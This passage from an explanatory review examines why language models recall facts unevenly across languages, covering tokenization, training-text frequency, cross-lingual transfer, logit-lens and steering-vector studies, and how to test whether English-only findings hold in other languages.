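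The Bengali token count also overstates the amount of text. The researchers counted with Qwen's tokenizer, which used an average of about 71 tokens per Bengali passage and 14 to 38 per passage in the other languages. The passages differ in content, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the tokenizer splits Bengali unusually finely. This could lower the Bengali score in two ways, since the model has more pieces to predict for each name and the test ranks options by their average score per token. Fine splitting is a less likely cause of the low Swahili score because Swahili passages averaged 23 tokens.

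None of these studies changes only the language family while keeping script, training text and tokenizer fixed. Janeiro and colleagues came closest with their experiment on matched texts and tokenizers, but they compared English with Spanish, which are both Indo-European. The experiment could be repeated with Spanish and Indonesian, using translations of the same English text, to change the family but keep the alphabet. Differences in grammar and translation quality would remain, but a large gap in recall between those two models would be much better evidence for an effect of family than any of the scores above.

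## Finding out what causes a gap

Suppose a model answers correctly in English that the composer Adolphe Adam died in Paris but gets the question wrong in Greek. The fact may appear too rarely in the Greek training text for the model to learn it from that text. The model may have learned the fact from English or French text but fail to retrieve it when asked in Greek. Or it may retrieve the right city but give it in the wrong language or form, such as "Paris" instead of *Παρίσι*.

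A model can miss a fact both because it is rare in one language's text and because the model fails to reach the stored fact. If a fact is rare in Greek text but common in French text, for example, the model can answer in Greek only by carrying the fact over from French. A developer might add Greek text to fix rarity, whereas a better prompt may be enough to bring out a stored fact.

### Steps for one missed fact

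1. Ask the Greek question several times and in several wordings, and accept every valid name and form. If the model is sometimes right, the fact is within reach and the miss may be partly chance.
2. Ask in other languages, including the one whose texts are most likely to mention the fact (here French). If every answer is wrong, there is no evidence that the model stored the fact. If one is right, check that the subject's name doesn't give the answer away and that the answer isn't the model's default in that language.
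3. Look at the wrong Greek answer. If it is the right city in Latin letters or in the wrong case, the model found the fact and expressed it badly.
4. Ask the model to translate "Paris" into Greek. If it can't, it would probably have failed even with the fact in hand.
5. With access to the model's weights, decode its intermediate layers. A correct English answer there, followed by a wrong Greek one, suggests that the translation step failed. If no correct answer appears, the model probably never reached the fact.
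6. With access to the training text, count the Greek documents that mention both Adam and Paris. If there are many, rarity is an unlikely cause.

The first four steps work with any model. Few developers publish their training text, so the last step is often impossible.

### Counting how often the model saw a fact

When researchers can't count individual facts, they often use the amount of text in a language instead. Zhao and colleagues compared multilingual BERT's P@1 on mLAMA with the size of each language's Wikipedia. Across 53 languages, the correlation was 0.44 for full articles and 0.51 for abstracts (the opening summaries), which means the size of the abstracts accounts for about a quarter of the variation in scores. In a shorter version of the study published in 2025, they again conclude that the amount of text has a limited effect.

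Individual languages can be far from the trend. The model scored 12.1% in Afrikaans and 1.3% in Japanese, although Japanese had about ten times as much training text. Tokenization explains part of this, since scores fell as answers took up more tokens (a correlation of −0.81). The size of a language's Wikipedia also doesn't show whether it mentions a particular fact.

Zhao and colleagues searched the Wikipedia text for each fact that the model got right. In Afrikaans, they found no passage containing both subject and object for 76% of the correct answers, compared with 6% in English. On average across languages, 25.8% of the answers without such a passage shared tokens with the subject, and another 22.0% could be guessed from a name. The remaining 52.2% are the best candidates for transfer from another language.

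To see whether the model stores a fact once or separately for each language, researchers compared its neurons, the units whose activity makes up its internal state, across languages. For each correct answer, they picked the 50 neurons whose activity differed most from their own averages for other facts of the same relation. On average, two languages shared about 19 of these 50 neurons.

Which languages showed similar neuron activity varied between facts. For the city where William Pitt the Younger worked, English and German showed similar activity, and so did Indonesian and Malay, but the two pairs differed. Zhao and colleagues call a fact independent if the languages use different neurons for it. If the neurons are similar, they call the fact shared when both languages' texts contain it and transferred when one language's texts do not. Similar activity is only indirect evidence that the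 model stores a fact in the same place for both languages, because it could also come from names that the languages spell alike.

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1.7 7B, a mostly English generative model whose developers published its training text and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). For 1,197 KLAR facts in 12 languages, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the object. In the last checkpoint they used, the probability of a correct answer rose almost linearly with the logarithm of this count (a correlation of 0.93). Each probability is an average over many facts, so the correlation for individual facts would be lower.

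The same upward trend appeared within each language. In Russian, the model was almost always right about facts found in more than 1,000 documents. Liu and colleagues then looked for the frequency cut-off in each language that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Language | Best cut-off, documents | Facts the rule sorted correctly | Right answers below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
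| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |
| Greek | 483 | 84% | 190 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Turkish | 3,068 | 64% | 373 |
| French | 19 | 64% | 134 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |

The rule is less informative than these percentages suggest. The model gets about 80% of the English facts right, so always predicting a right answer would be correct almost as often as the rule, which is correct 82% of the time. In Arabic and Greek, nearly all of the rule's errors were on facts that the model got right despite a low count. The cut-off is high enough that an Arabic fact with 3,000 documents counts as low.

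The counts for French and Spanish are also flawed because a document that mentions "France" and "Paris" counts for both English and French, so we can't tell which language the model learned the fact from. Arabic and Greek use different scripts from English, which makes their counts more reliable.

Liu and colleagues attribute most of the right answers below the cut-off to transfer from English. Their evidence is that, among low-count facts, the model's internal representations of a question and its English version were more similar when the model answered correctly than when it didn't. But many of the right answers were about continents or religions, where guessing works best because there are few possible answers.

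The checkpoints also suggest that script matters more than language family. Accuracy stopped rising early in Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Greek, but kept rising in Catalan, French, Spanish and Turkish, which all use the Latin alphabet.

Counting can't show whether a right answer came from direct learning, transfer or guessing. Oji and colleagues separated the three in Persian by deleting the subjects from the Persian text, which ruled out direct learning, and using wrong options that were hard to reject, which limited guessing. This is the strongest of these methods, but it requires training a new model.

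### Recalling a fact in one language only

If a model answers correctly in one language and wrongly in another, it may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it in the second language. That could be why multilingual BERT recalled half of its X-FACTR facts in only one language. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it named the developer of Tencent QQ only in Chinese because Chinese text mentions the company more often. But the answer is part of the subject's name, so the model may have copied it in Chinese.

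Pooling, which takes the answer given in the most languages, shows more directly that the model had the missing facts. Kassner and colleagues found that pooling beat English alone by six points on LAMA, and by just as much on the subset without easily guessed names (from 25.7% to 32.1%), so guessing from names explains little of the improvement. Some of the improvement probably comes from cancelling out each language's default answers, and pooling can't separate that effect from recovering stored facts.

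Newer models also answer hard questions inconsistently across languages. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, asked two models 383 questions about local knowledge in 12 languages. GLM-4.5-Air was right in every language on 9 questions, wrong in every language on 172 and right in only some languages on 202. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6, 221 and 156.

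They warn that some of the inconsistency comes from differences between runs, which are much larger in languages with little training text. A model that answers a question correctly in English and wrongly in Bengali may get it right in Bengali on another run. The number of inconsistent questions also tends to grow with the number of languages tested.

Bandarkar and colleagues also found evidence inside the models, both of which are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has many small blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. For each question, the researchers looked for experts that the model used more in the languages where it was right. Switching off about 20 such experts, out of roughly 6,000, made the model fail in over 40% of cases. This suggests that the model sometimes fails because a question in one language does not activate the parts that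 hold the answer. The other cases fit the researchers' view that these models spread a fact over many parts.

### Recovering facts through another language

A tester can try to reach a stored fact by having the model work in another language. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tried this with six models on two datasets. ECLeKTic has facts about people and things with a Wikipedia article in only one of the test languages, and CLIKE has facts that appear in Wikipedia in all 13 of its languages. Poor results on ECLeKTic alone would suggest a problem transferring facts between languages. Wrong answers on CLIKE are harder to attribute to missing text.

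The instructions were always in the language of the question. In one version, the model first reasoned about where the fact came from, then chose a language to work in and translated its answer back. This raised accuracy by 16 points on CLIKE and 15 on ECLeKTic compared with answering directly. Reasoning in the language of the question raised it by 7 and 6 points, so more than half of the gain came from changing language. Always working in English raised it by 12 and 9 points.

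The table shows CLIKE results for seven languages. In the last two columns, a question counts as answered if at least one of 13 attempts was right.

| Language of the question | One direct answer | 13 attempts in the same language | One attempt in each of 13 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.5% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Spanish | 66.5% | 84.2% | 87.9% |
| Russian | 50.2% | 72.3% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 43.3% | 66.9% | 83.7% |
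| Bengali | 44.4% | 69.8% | 82.0% |
| Japanese | 39.3% | 68.5% | 86.2% |
| Chinese | 37.3% | 63.6% | 80.1% |

Repeating the question in the same language helps a lot, partly because 13 attempts allow more lucky answers. In English and Spanish, using other languages adds only another 3 or 4 points. In the other five languages it adds 12 to 18, which suggests that the models have stored many facts that they can't easily retrieve when asked in those languages.

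Using different languages also produces more varied guesses, so these figures may overstate the benefit. A stricter comparison uses the most common answer from the 13 attempts, which was correct 72.3% of the time on average with 13 languages and 61.2% with 13 attempts in the same language. This 11-point difference is better evidence of stored facts, because an occasional lucky guess is rarely the most common answer.

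A model that fails in every language tested may not have the fact at all. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tests for this with questions about particular regions, asked in the original language and in English translation. It calls a question "knowledge-dark" if a group of 23 models does no better than chance in either language. These questions are concentrated in certain countries. When a model is right in only one of the two languages, the researchers suspect that it has the fact but can't retrieve it in the other, though they note that poor translation could produce the same pattern.

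### When the language of the question suggests the answer

A model that defaults to certain answers in one language can appear to recall facts better in that language. When Kassner and colleagues queried multilingual BERT in Italian and English about where the same things were created, it predicted Italy 167 times in Italian and 56 times in English.

The same problem affects Aggarwal and colleagues' finding that models do better when a question is asked in the language of the country it is about. For example, several models correctly placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic but not in English or Swahili. They may have learned this from Arabic training text, or they may give Saudi Arabia as a default answer when asked in Arabic.

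To see how strong the effect of default answers could be, suppose a model knows 44% of the facts about each of the 13 countries in the test. When it doesn't know the answer, it names the country associated with the language half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other twelve.

- Error rate for the language's own country: 56% × 1/2 = 28%
- Error rate for other countries: 56% − (56% × 1/2 × 1/12) = about 54%

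Default answers alone could therefore produce a gap like the one Aggarwal and colleagues found for languages with little training text (29.5% and 53.9%), but they may not have caused that gap. A tester could check by counting how often the model names the country associated with the language when the right answer is another country.

Diskind and colleagues' results suggest that the match between language and fact also has a real effect. Not all of their ECLeKTic questions have a country as the answer, so a default country helps less. Choosing the language by the fact's origin still worked better on these questions than always using English, and slightly better than telling the model which language's Wikipedia had the article (53.1% compared with 51.0%).

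### Finding the answer and expressing it wrongly

Scoring a model's answers twice, once counting only those in the language of the question and once also counting those in English, shows how often it gives the right answer in the wrong language. Jiang and colleagues did this for multilingual BERT before and after two kinds of further training. One used ordinary Wikipedia sentences, and the other, called code-switched fine-tuning, swapped names in 30% of the sentences. Each cell gives the stricter score, then the score that also counts English answers.

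| Prompt language | Original model | After ordinary sentences | After swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 10.2% / 10.7% | 15.1% / 15.7% | 13.2% / 16.9% |
| Russian | 1.9% / 3.0% | 7.9% / 8.8% | 7.6% / 11.7% |
| Greek | 4.5% / 5.0% | 11.5% / 12.7% | 9.3% / 18.4% |

Counting English answers as correct adds about one point or less to the original model's score, so answering in the wrong language explains little of its gap with English. After training with swapped names, counting them adds nine points in Greek. The training sentences mentioned people and things from the test, so the model may have learned some of the facts during this training instead of getting better at recalling facts it already knew.

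Generative models can fail at this stage without visibly answering in English. *Paths Not Taken* examined how Llama-3.2-3B answers factual questions, using 2,862 checked triples in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. It used the logit lens, which decodes the model's internal state after each layer as if it were the last, to see which word the model would predict at that point.

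When the model correctly answered a Japanese question, the English answer began to rise in the ranking of predictions around layer 10 and was on average the top prediction by layer 21. The Japanese answer overtook it only in the last layers. The researchers propose that the model recalls the fact using the mechanism it uses for English, then converts the answer into the language of the question.

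In the five languages other than English, the model got only 21.3% of the questions right. In 21.7% of its errors, the correct English answer was visible at layer 21, and the researchers classify these as failures of conversion. They classify the other 78.3% as failures of recall.

The share of conversion errors depends on the layer examined. It is 12% at layer 20, between 22% and 25% from layer 21 to layer 25, and 51% at layer 26. Also, 123 of the model's 508 correct answers had no correct English answer at layer 21. Either the model doesn't always go through English, or the logit lens misses some of what the model is doing.

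The researchers tested each stage by changing it. When they asked the model to translate the answers directly, it got 56.1% right, so it could often translate words that it failed to produce in answer to a question. They then averaged the model's internal state over translation prompts and over factual questions, and added the difference to its state at layer 21:

new state = old state + (average state when translating − average state when answering facts)

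With this translation vector, the model correctly translated 67.7% of its correct English answers, up from 39.6%, averaged over the five languages. The vector for the recall stage is the model's state averaged over prompts with five worked examples, and it was added at layer 3. The table shows accuracy on one set of test questions.

| Language | Unchanged | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
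|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4% | 24.7% | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| Japanese | 6.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% | 33.9% |
| Korean | 10.5% | 24.2% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| French | 46.4% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Spanish | 36.2% | 41.2% | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| English | 61.3% | 58.9% | 72.2% | 63.7% |

Neither vector contains any particular fact, so the gains in Chinese, Japanese and Korean show that the model had stored many answers it did not give. The French results changed very little, perhaps because the model already converted most of its correct English answers into French.

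The recall vector also raised the English score by about 11 points, so besides helping the model reach facts from other languages, it probably makes clear that the prompt calls for a short factual answer. Five worked examples in the prompt helped more than the vector did. Some apparent failures of recall may therefore be failures to recognise the task, which a test with worked examples would avoid.

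The wording of prompts also explains some of the misses. The Japanese prompt for classifying animals is 象は生物学的に分類される, "elephants are biologically classified". This is a complete sentence, so "mammal" isn't a natural next word. A logit lens test would count a miss here as a failure of recall, even if the model encodes the fact that elephants are mammals.

Having the model translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back was less accurate than combining the two vectors. In one case, the model mistranslated a Chinese question about the original language of the novel *Notre-Dame de Paris* as a question about the cathedral and answered "Latin". A model that still fails after going through English may have mistranslated the question or the answer, so the failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact.

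The study covers one small model, ten relations and five languages besides English, and the researchers note that other models and language families may behave differently. *PolyFact* cites it along with two other studies that found similar failures in retrieving the stored fact or putting it into the right words.

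## Testing whether an English-only finding carries over

Many commonly repeated findings about how language models recall facts come from tests in English. A researcher can check whether one holds in other languages by rerunning the original comparison in a few of them.

1. Write the finding down as a claim about a score, a ranking or an explanation. "BERT-large recalls 32% of LAMA's Wikidata facts" is about a score, and no rerun can confirm it for Greek unless the two tests meet the condition of measurement invariance. Rankings and explanations are easier to retest.
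2. Choose languages that separate family, script and amount of text, as in the table below.
3. Rerun the comparison within each language, giving both models or methods the same facts, sentences and accepted answers. Repeat it with a second way of scoring.
4. Decide beforehand what would count as failure, including how small a difference counts as a tie.

| | Much text | Little text |
|---|---|---|
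| Indo-European, Latin script | Spanish | Afrikaans |
| Indo-European, other scripts | Russian | Punjabi |
| Other families, Latin script | Hungarian | Swahili |
| Other families, other scripts | Japanese | Tamil |

If a finding fails in Russian, Punjabi, Japanese and Tamil but holds in the other four languages, the likely reason is script. If it fails only in the right-hand column, the likely reason is the amount of text. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) report in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* that consistency between languages varies with both family and script, so a failure can't be explained if the test languages don't separate the two. Eight languages are a minimum because each has its own peculiarities.

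A sensible rule for eight languages might be to require the English result to reappear in at least seven. If each language independently had a 50% chance of matching the English result, at least seven would match 3.5% of the time (9 in 256), and at least six would match 14% of the time. The real chance of a false pass is higher, because results for languages within one model are not independent.

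*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) shows why the rule for deciding whether a finding carries over should be set before testing. It ranks facts by a score that predicts which ones a model will fail to recall, and tests the ranking separately in ten languages. A random order would score 0.5. With Llama-2-7B, the ranking beat that in nine languages and fell just short in Japanese (0.497). With Qwen2.5-14B, it fell short only in Chinese (0.474). For both models, the finding carries over if the rule requires success in nine of the ten languages, but not if it requires all ten.

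### "A single-language model beats a multilingual one"

The table shows the single-language model's lead over multilingual BERT on X-FACTR, in percentage points, under two ways of filling the blanks. For Dutch and Spanish with the simpler method, Jiang and colleagues report only which model scored higher, so those cells give the direction without a number.

| Language | All blanks at once | By confidence |
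|---|---|---|
| English | +4.35 | −1.47 |
| French | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| Dutch | behind | −3.37 |
| Spanish | behind | −1.40 |
| Russian | +4.90 | +4.26 |
| Chinese | +2.97 | +3.45 |
| Turkish | +1.36 | +1.05 |
| Greek | −1.49 | −4.28 |

Outside English, the single-language model wins clearly in three languages, loses in three and ties in French, which is about what chance would produce. The English result is also the least stable in the table, because it reverses when the method of filling the blanks changes. Trying both methods in English would have shown that there was no consistent result to carry over to other languages.

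Jiang and colleagues mainly suspect the training text, but they also suggest that multilingual BERT may be too small to memorise names in all its languages. If that were the explanation, the single-language model should do better in every language, and it doesn't.

Results from newer models don't support the claim any better. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* tested models in six languages on 3,300 four-option quiz questions. In German, LLaMmlein-7B, trained only on German text, got 46% right. Salamandra-7B, a highly multilingual model of the same size, got 55%, and Qwen-3.5-9B got 40%. In English, the English-focused OLMo-3-7B got 38% and Salamandra-7B got 59%. The comparison is rough because the models were trained on different amounts of text and the researchers ran chat models without their usual chat format. The claim fails the transfer test, and anyone choosing a model needs to compare the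 candidates in the language they will use.

### "Multilingual BERT beats XLM-R"

This claim is true in English under both methods of filling the blanks, but not in Russian.

| Language | Multilingual BERT, at once | XLM-R, at once | Multilingual BERT, by confidence | XLM-R, by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.57% | 8.19% | 12.00% | 4.43% |
| French | 10.21% | 4.70% | 6.30% | 2.90% |
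| Hungarian | 2.54% | 0.86% | 3.16% | 0.86% |
| Swahili | 6.24% | 3.66% | 6.02% | 2.86% |
| Tagalog | 5.41% | 2.80% | 4.62% | 2.33% |
| Vietnamese | 8.34% | 8.52% | 9.20% | 9.51% |
| Russian | 1.87% | 5.26% | 2.54% | 5.53% |
| Korean | 4.08% | 5.11% | 4.70% | 5.64% |
| Japanese | 0.85% | 2.30% | 1.51% | 4.41% |
| Chinese | 2.50% | 4.63% | 6.62% | 5.30% |

Multilingual BERT scores higher than XLM-R in Latin-alphabet languages from four families. XLM-R scores higher in Russian, Korean and Japanese, and in Chinese with the simpler method. Script is therefore a better predictor of the higher-scoring model than language family is. Turkish is an exception, since it uses the Latin alphabet but XLM-R scored 3.09% and multilingual BERT 2.00%.

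Jiang and colleagues were surprised that XLM-R was weak in the languages with the most text, because it does better than multilingual BERT at tasks such as parsing sentences. They conjecture that XLM-R learned to group words into broad classes and, as a result, distinguishes individual names less well. To answer a probe correctly, a model must choose "Paris" rather than just some city. But a model that distinguishes names poorly should do so in Russian too.

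Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Multilingual Language Model with Massive Multilingual Knowledge Triples*, offer two other explanations. XLM-R has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, compared with 120,000 for multilingual BERT, so there are more possible wrong answers. It was also trained on web pages, whereas multilingual BERT was trained on Wikipedia, where this kind of fact appears more often.

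XLM was also trained on Wikipedia, so its scores offer a rough check on the Wikipedia explanation. It scored 9.03% in English, close to XLM-R and far below multilingual BERT, so Wikipedia alone does not explain multilingual BERT's lead in English. It scored 2.29% in Russian, close to multilingual BERT and far below XLM-R, which fits the idea that web text helped XLM-R in Russian.

Vocabulary size isn't decisive either. Liu and colleagues trained XLM-R further on web text and on sentences generated from Wikidata, without changing its vocabulary. Its English score on X-FACTR rose from 4.5% to 8.6%, about the same as multilingual BERT's 8.4%. X-FACTR's facts also come from Wikidata, so the score may have risen because the model was trained on the facts being tested.

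They rescored the original models with X-FACTR's published code, and the results differ a good deal from the first set. Multilingual BERT still scored higher than XLM-R in English, and XLM-R still scored higher in Japanese (1.8% to 1.0%), but the two tied in Korean, and multilingual BERT scored higher in Chinese (4.5% to 1.0%). The evidence that the English ranking reverses is therefore strongest in Japanese. They did not test Russian, so the evidence for a reversal there rests on a single study.

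### "The simplest decoding is good enough"

In English, filling all the blanks at once did about as well as any more elaborate method, but in Chinese, confidence-based filling nearly tripled the score. A researcher could have predicted that the English result wouldn't carry over without running the model, because more elaborate decoding helps with answers of several tokens, and tokenizing the answers shows how many of those a language has. In Greek, where 94% of the answers have several tokens, the score rose from 4.49% to 6.77%, while in French, which has many one-token answers, it fell from 10.21% to 6.30%.

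The explanation for a ranking of decoding methods therefore carries over to other languages better than the ranking itself. The claim that elaborate decoding isn't worthwhile is wrong for Chinese, but the claim that it is worthwhile where nearly all answers are long fits English, Chinese, Greek and French.

### "Models contradict themselves when the wording changes"

Elazar and colleagues had shown in 2021 that English models often fill a blank differently when someone rewords the sentence, as in "Albert Einstein was born in ____" and "Albert Einstein is originally from ____". In *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, Fierro and Søgaard tested this in 46 languages. They translated the English wordings by machine, which gave about nine per relation in each language, and let multilingual BERT and XLM-R choose among all the objects of a relation. For each fact, they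 compared every pair of wordings:

consistency = pairs of wordings that get the same answer ÷ all pairs of wordings

Nine wordings make 36 pairs. If a model answers "Ulm" to six of them and "Berlin" to three, 15 + 3 = 18 pairs agree, and its consistency on that fact is 0.5. Consistency doesn't require the answers to be right, but a stricter measure, consistency-accuracy, counts only pairs in which both answers are correct.

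| Model and language | Consistency | Accuracy | Consistency-accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, English | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Multilingual BERT, English | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Multilingual BERT, Japanese | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Multilingual BERT, Chinese | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Consistency averaged 0.43 across all the languages for both multilingual models. It was lower in the other languages than in English, although Vietnamese was close. The English finding therefore carries over, since the models give inconsistent answers in every language tested.

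Its size is less certain. Japanese looks as consistent as English only because the model often gives the same common wrong answer to every wording, as the stricter measure shows. Even ending each sentence with a full stop affects the results. With one, consistency was 0.55 in Japanese and 0.46 in Chinese, and English BERT's accuracy was 0.39 instead of 0.32.

Faulty translations could also make a model look inconsistent. Native speakers who checked 11 of the languages rejected 16% of the wordings they saw. At that rate, about 29% of pairs of wordings would include at least one bad one (1 − 0.84²). But correcting the wordings improved consistency and accuracy by only one or two points in a couple of languages, so translation errors probably explain only a small part of the gap with English.

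### "Larger models recall more facts"

Qi and colleagues tested this on BLOOM, a family of generative models that share a tokenizer and differ in size. They measured accuracy on the 17-language version of BMLAMA, where guessing scores about 10%, and used RankC to measure agreement between languages.

RankC compares how a model orders the candidate answers in two languages, whether or not its top answer is right. A model whose top answers always matched in the two languages would score at least 63% on BMLAMA.

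| | BLOOM, 560 million parameters | BLOOM, 7.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, English | 42.2% | 56.4% |
| Accuracy, Spanish | 29.7% | 45.3% |
| Accuracy, Vietnamese | 26.7% | 41.9% |
| Accuracy, Arabic | 14.9% | 24.7% |
| Accuracy, Greek | 19.1% | 20.4% |
| Accuracy, Hungarian | 16.6% | 16.8% |
| Accuracy, Russian | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| Accuracy, mean of 17 languages | 21.1% | 27.8% |
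| RankC, mean of all pairs | 23.1% | 26.3% |

BLOOM's developers trained it on seven of the 17 languages: English, French, Spanish, Catalan, Vietnamese, Arabic and Chinese. Accuracy rose by an average of 12.5 points in those seven and 2.6 points in the other ten. The finding carries over to languages in the training data, regardless of family, but hardly at all to the others.

Consistency between languages rose with model size, though more slowly than accuracy. Random orderings would score about 16% on RankC, so consistency rose from roughly 7 to 10 points above chance, while accuracy rose from about 11 to 18. Qi and colleagues conclude that size does not visibly improve consistency, but subtracting chance makes the contrast with accuracy smaller.

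"Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models" also shows why consistency matters when a stored fact is edited only in English. After an English edit to make BLOOM-3b prefer "Microsoft" to "Apple" as Steve Jobs's employer, "Microsoft" got 81% of the weight between the two options in English, 88% in Spanish and 76% in Vietnamese, but only 19% in Hungarian and 9% in Greek. Spanish and Vietnamese have high RankC scores with English, while Hungarian and Greek have low ones. With only six test sentences, this is an illustration, but the edit carried over to Vietnamese and mostly did not carry over to Greek, even though Greek is related to English.

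Newer models complicate the picture. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* tested 12 models on KLAR and measured overlap, the facts a model gets right in both of two languages divided by those it gets right in at least one. From the one-billion to the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, average accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.73 and overlap from 0.51 to 0.78. This looks like the reverse of the BLOOM result, but overlap depends on accuracy in a way that RankC does not. If a model had accuracy *p* in both languages and its errors were unrelated, overlap would be:

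*p*² ÷ (2*p* − *p*²) = *p* ÷ (2 − *p*)

That gives 0.34 for the small Gemma and 0.57 for the large one. Better accuracy alone would therefore produce about 23 of the 27 points.

The mix of languages in a model's training text can matter more than its size. On BMLAMA, *PolyFact* reports a RankC score of 37.0 for OLMo-2-7B, which was trained mostly on English, and 43.6 for the more multilingual Qwen-2.5-7B. That difference is about twice BLOOM's gain from a nearly 13-fold increase in parameters. Even Qwen answered only 5.3% of *PolyFact*'s own questions correctly in all 12 languages.

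A trend with model size can also reverse between model families, as it does between Gemma and OLMo-2, so studying only one of them would have given the wrong rule for the other. Adding the subject's English name in brackets to a question in another language raised Gemma's accuracy, relative to its starting score, by 13.7% in the smallest version and 4.1% in the largest. In OLMo-2, the relative gain rose from 11.2% in the smallest version to 31.6% in the largest.

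As of late 2026, there is clear evidence that larger models know more, but it is unclear whether they close the gap with English. *INCLUDE-2.0* found that larger open models were more accurate on questions not tied to a region, but the estimated narrowing of the gap was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Bandarkar and colleagues argue that scaling has moved inconsistency to new tasks, and that inconsistency is more common for rare facts. Results outside factual recall are mixed. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) found that the gap in school mathematics shrank with size, from 13.4 to 4.1 points in Gemma 3, while *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) found that it mostly grew with size when Qwen-3.5 was tested as an agent. The evidence supports saying that larger models recall more facts in any language with a real share of the training text, but not that they treat languages more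 equally.

### Judging a paper that tested only English

Before repeating a claim from an English-only paper, a reader can ask:

1. Is it about a score, a ranking or an explanation?
2. Does it survive a change of scoring method in English?
3. Does it depend on something English has more of, such as one-token answers, objects at the end of the sentence or training text?
4. Has anyone rerun it within other languages, and did those languages differ in family, script and amount of text?

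The table lists six claims that a paper might make after testing two models, A and B, on English facts. The right-hand column gives wording that the evidence would support if nobody had rerun the paper's experiments.

| Claim in the paper | What decides it | What a reader may write |
|---|---|---|
| A recalls 60% of the facts | Scores belong to one test in one language | "A recalled 60% of the facts tested in English." Nothing about other languages. |
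| A beats B | Rankings have reversed between languages | "A beat B in English. The order may differ elsewhere." |
| A simple way of getting answers works as well as a complex one | How many tokens the answers take | "This held in English, where many answers are short. It may fail where nearly all are long." |
| A recalls facts better when its training text mentions them often | Liu, Wang and colleagues found the same trend in each of 12 languages | "This probably holds in other languages, though how many mentions a fact needs may differ." |
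| A changes its answer when the wording changes | Tests in 46 languages found this, with older models | "Expect the same in other languages, and probably more of it." |
| Larger versions of A recall more facts | Whether the language is in the training data | "Expect gains in the languages A learned from. The gap with English may remain." |

The same questions apply to a paper that covers several languages. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* covers English, French, Italian, Spanish, German and Dutch, which all belong to one family, share an alphabet and have plenty of text available. All six would fall in the same cell of the language table at the start of this section, so a result that held in all of them would still be untested in Russian, Swahili or Japanese.
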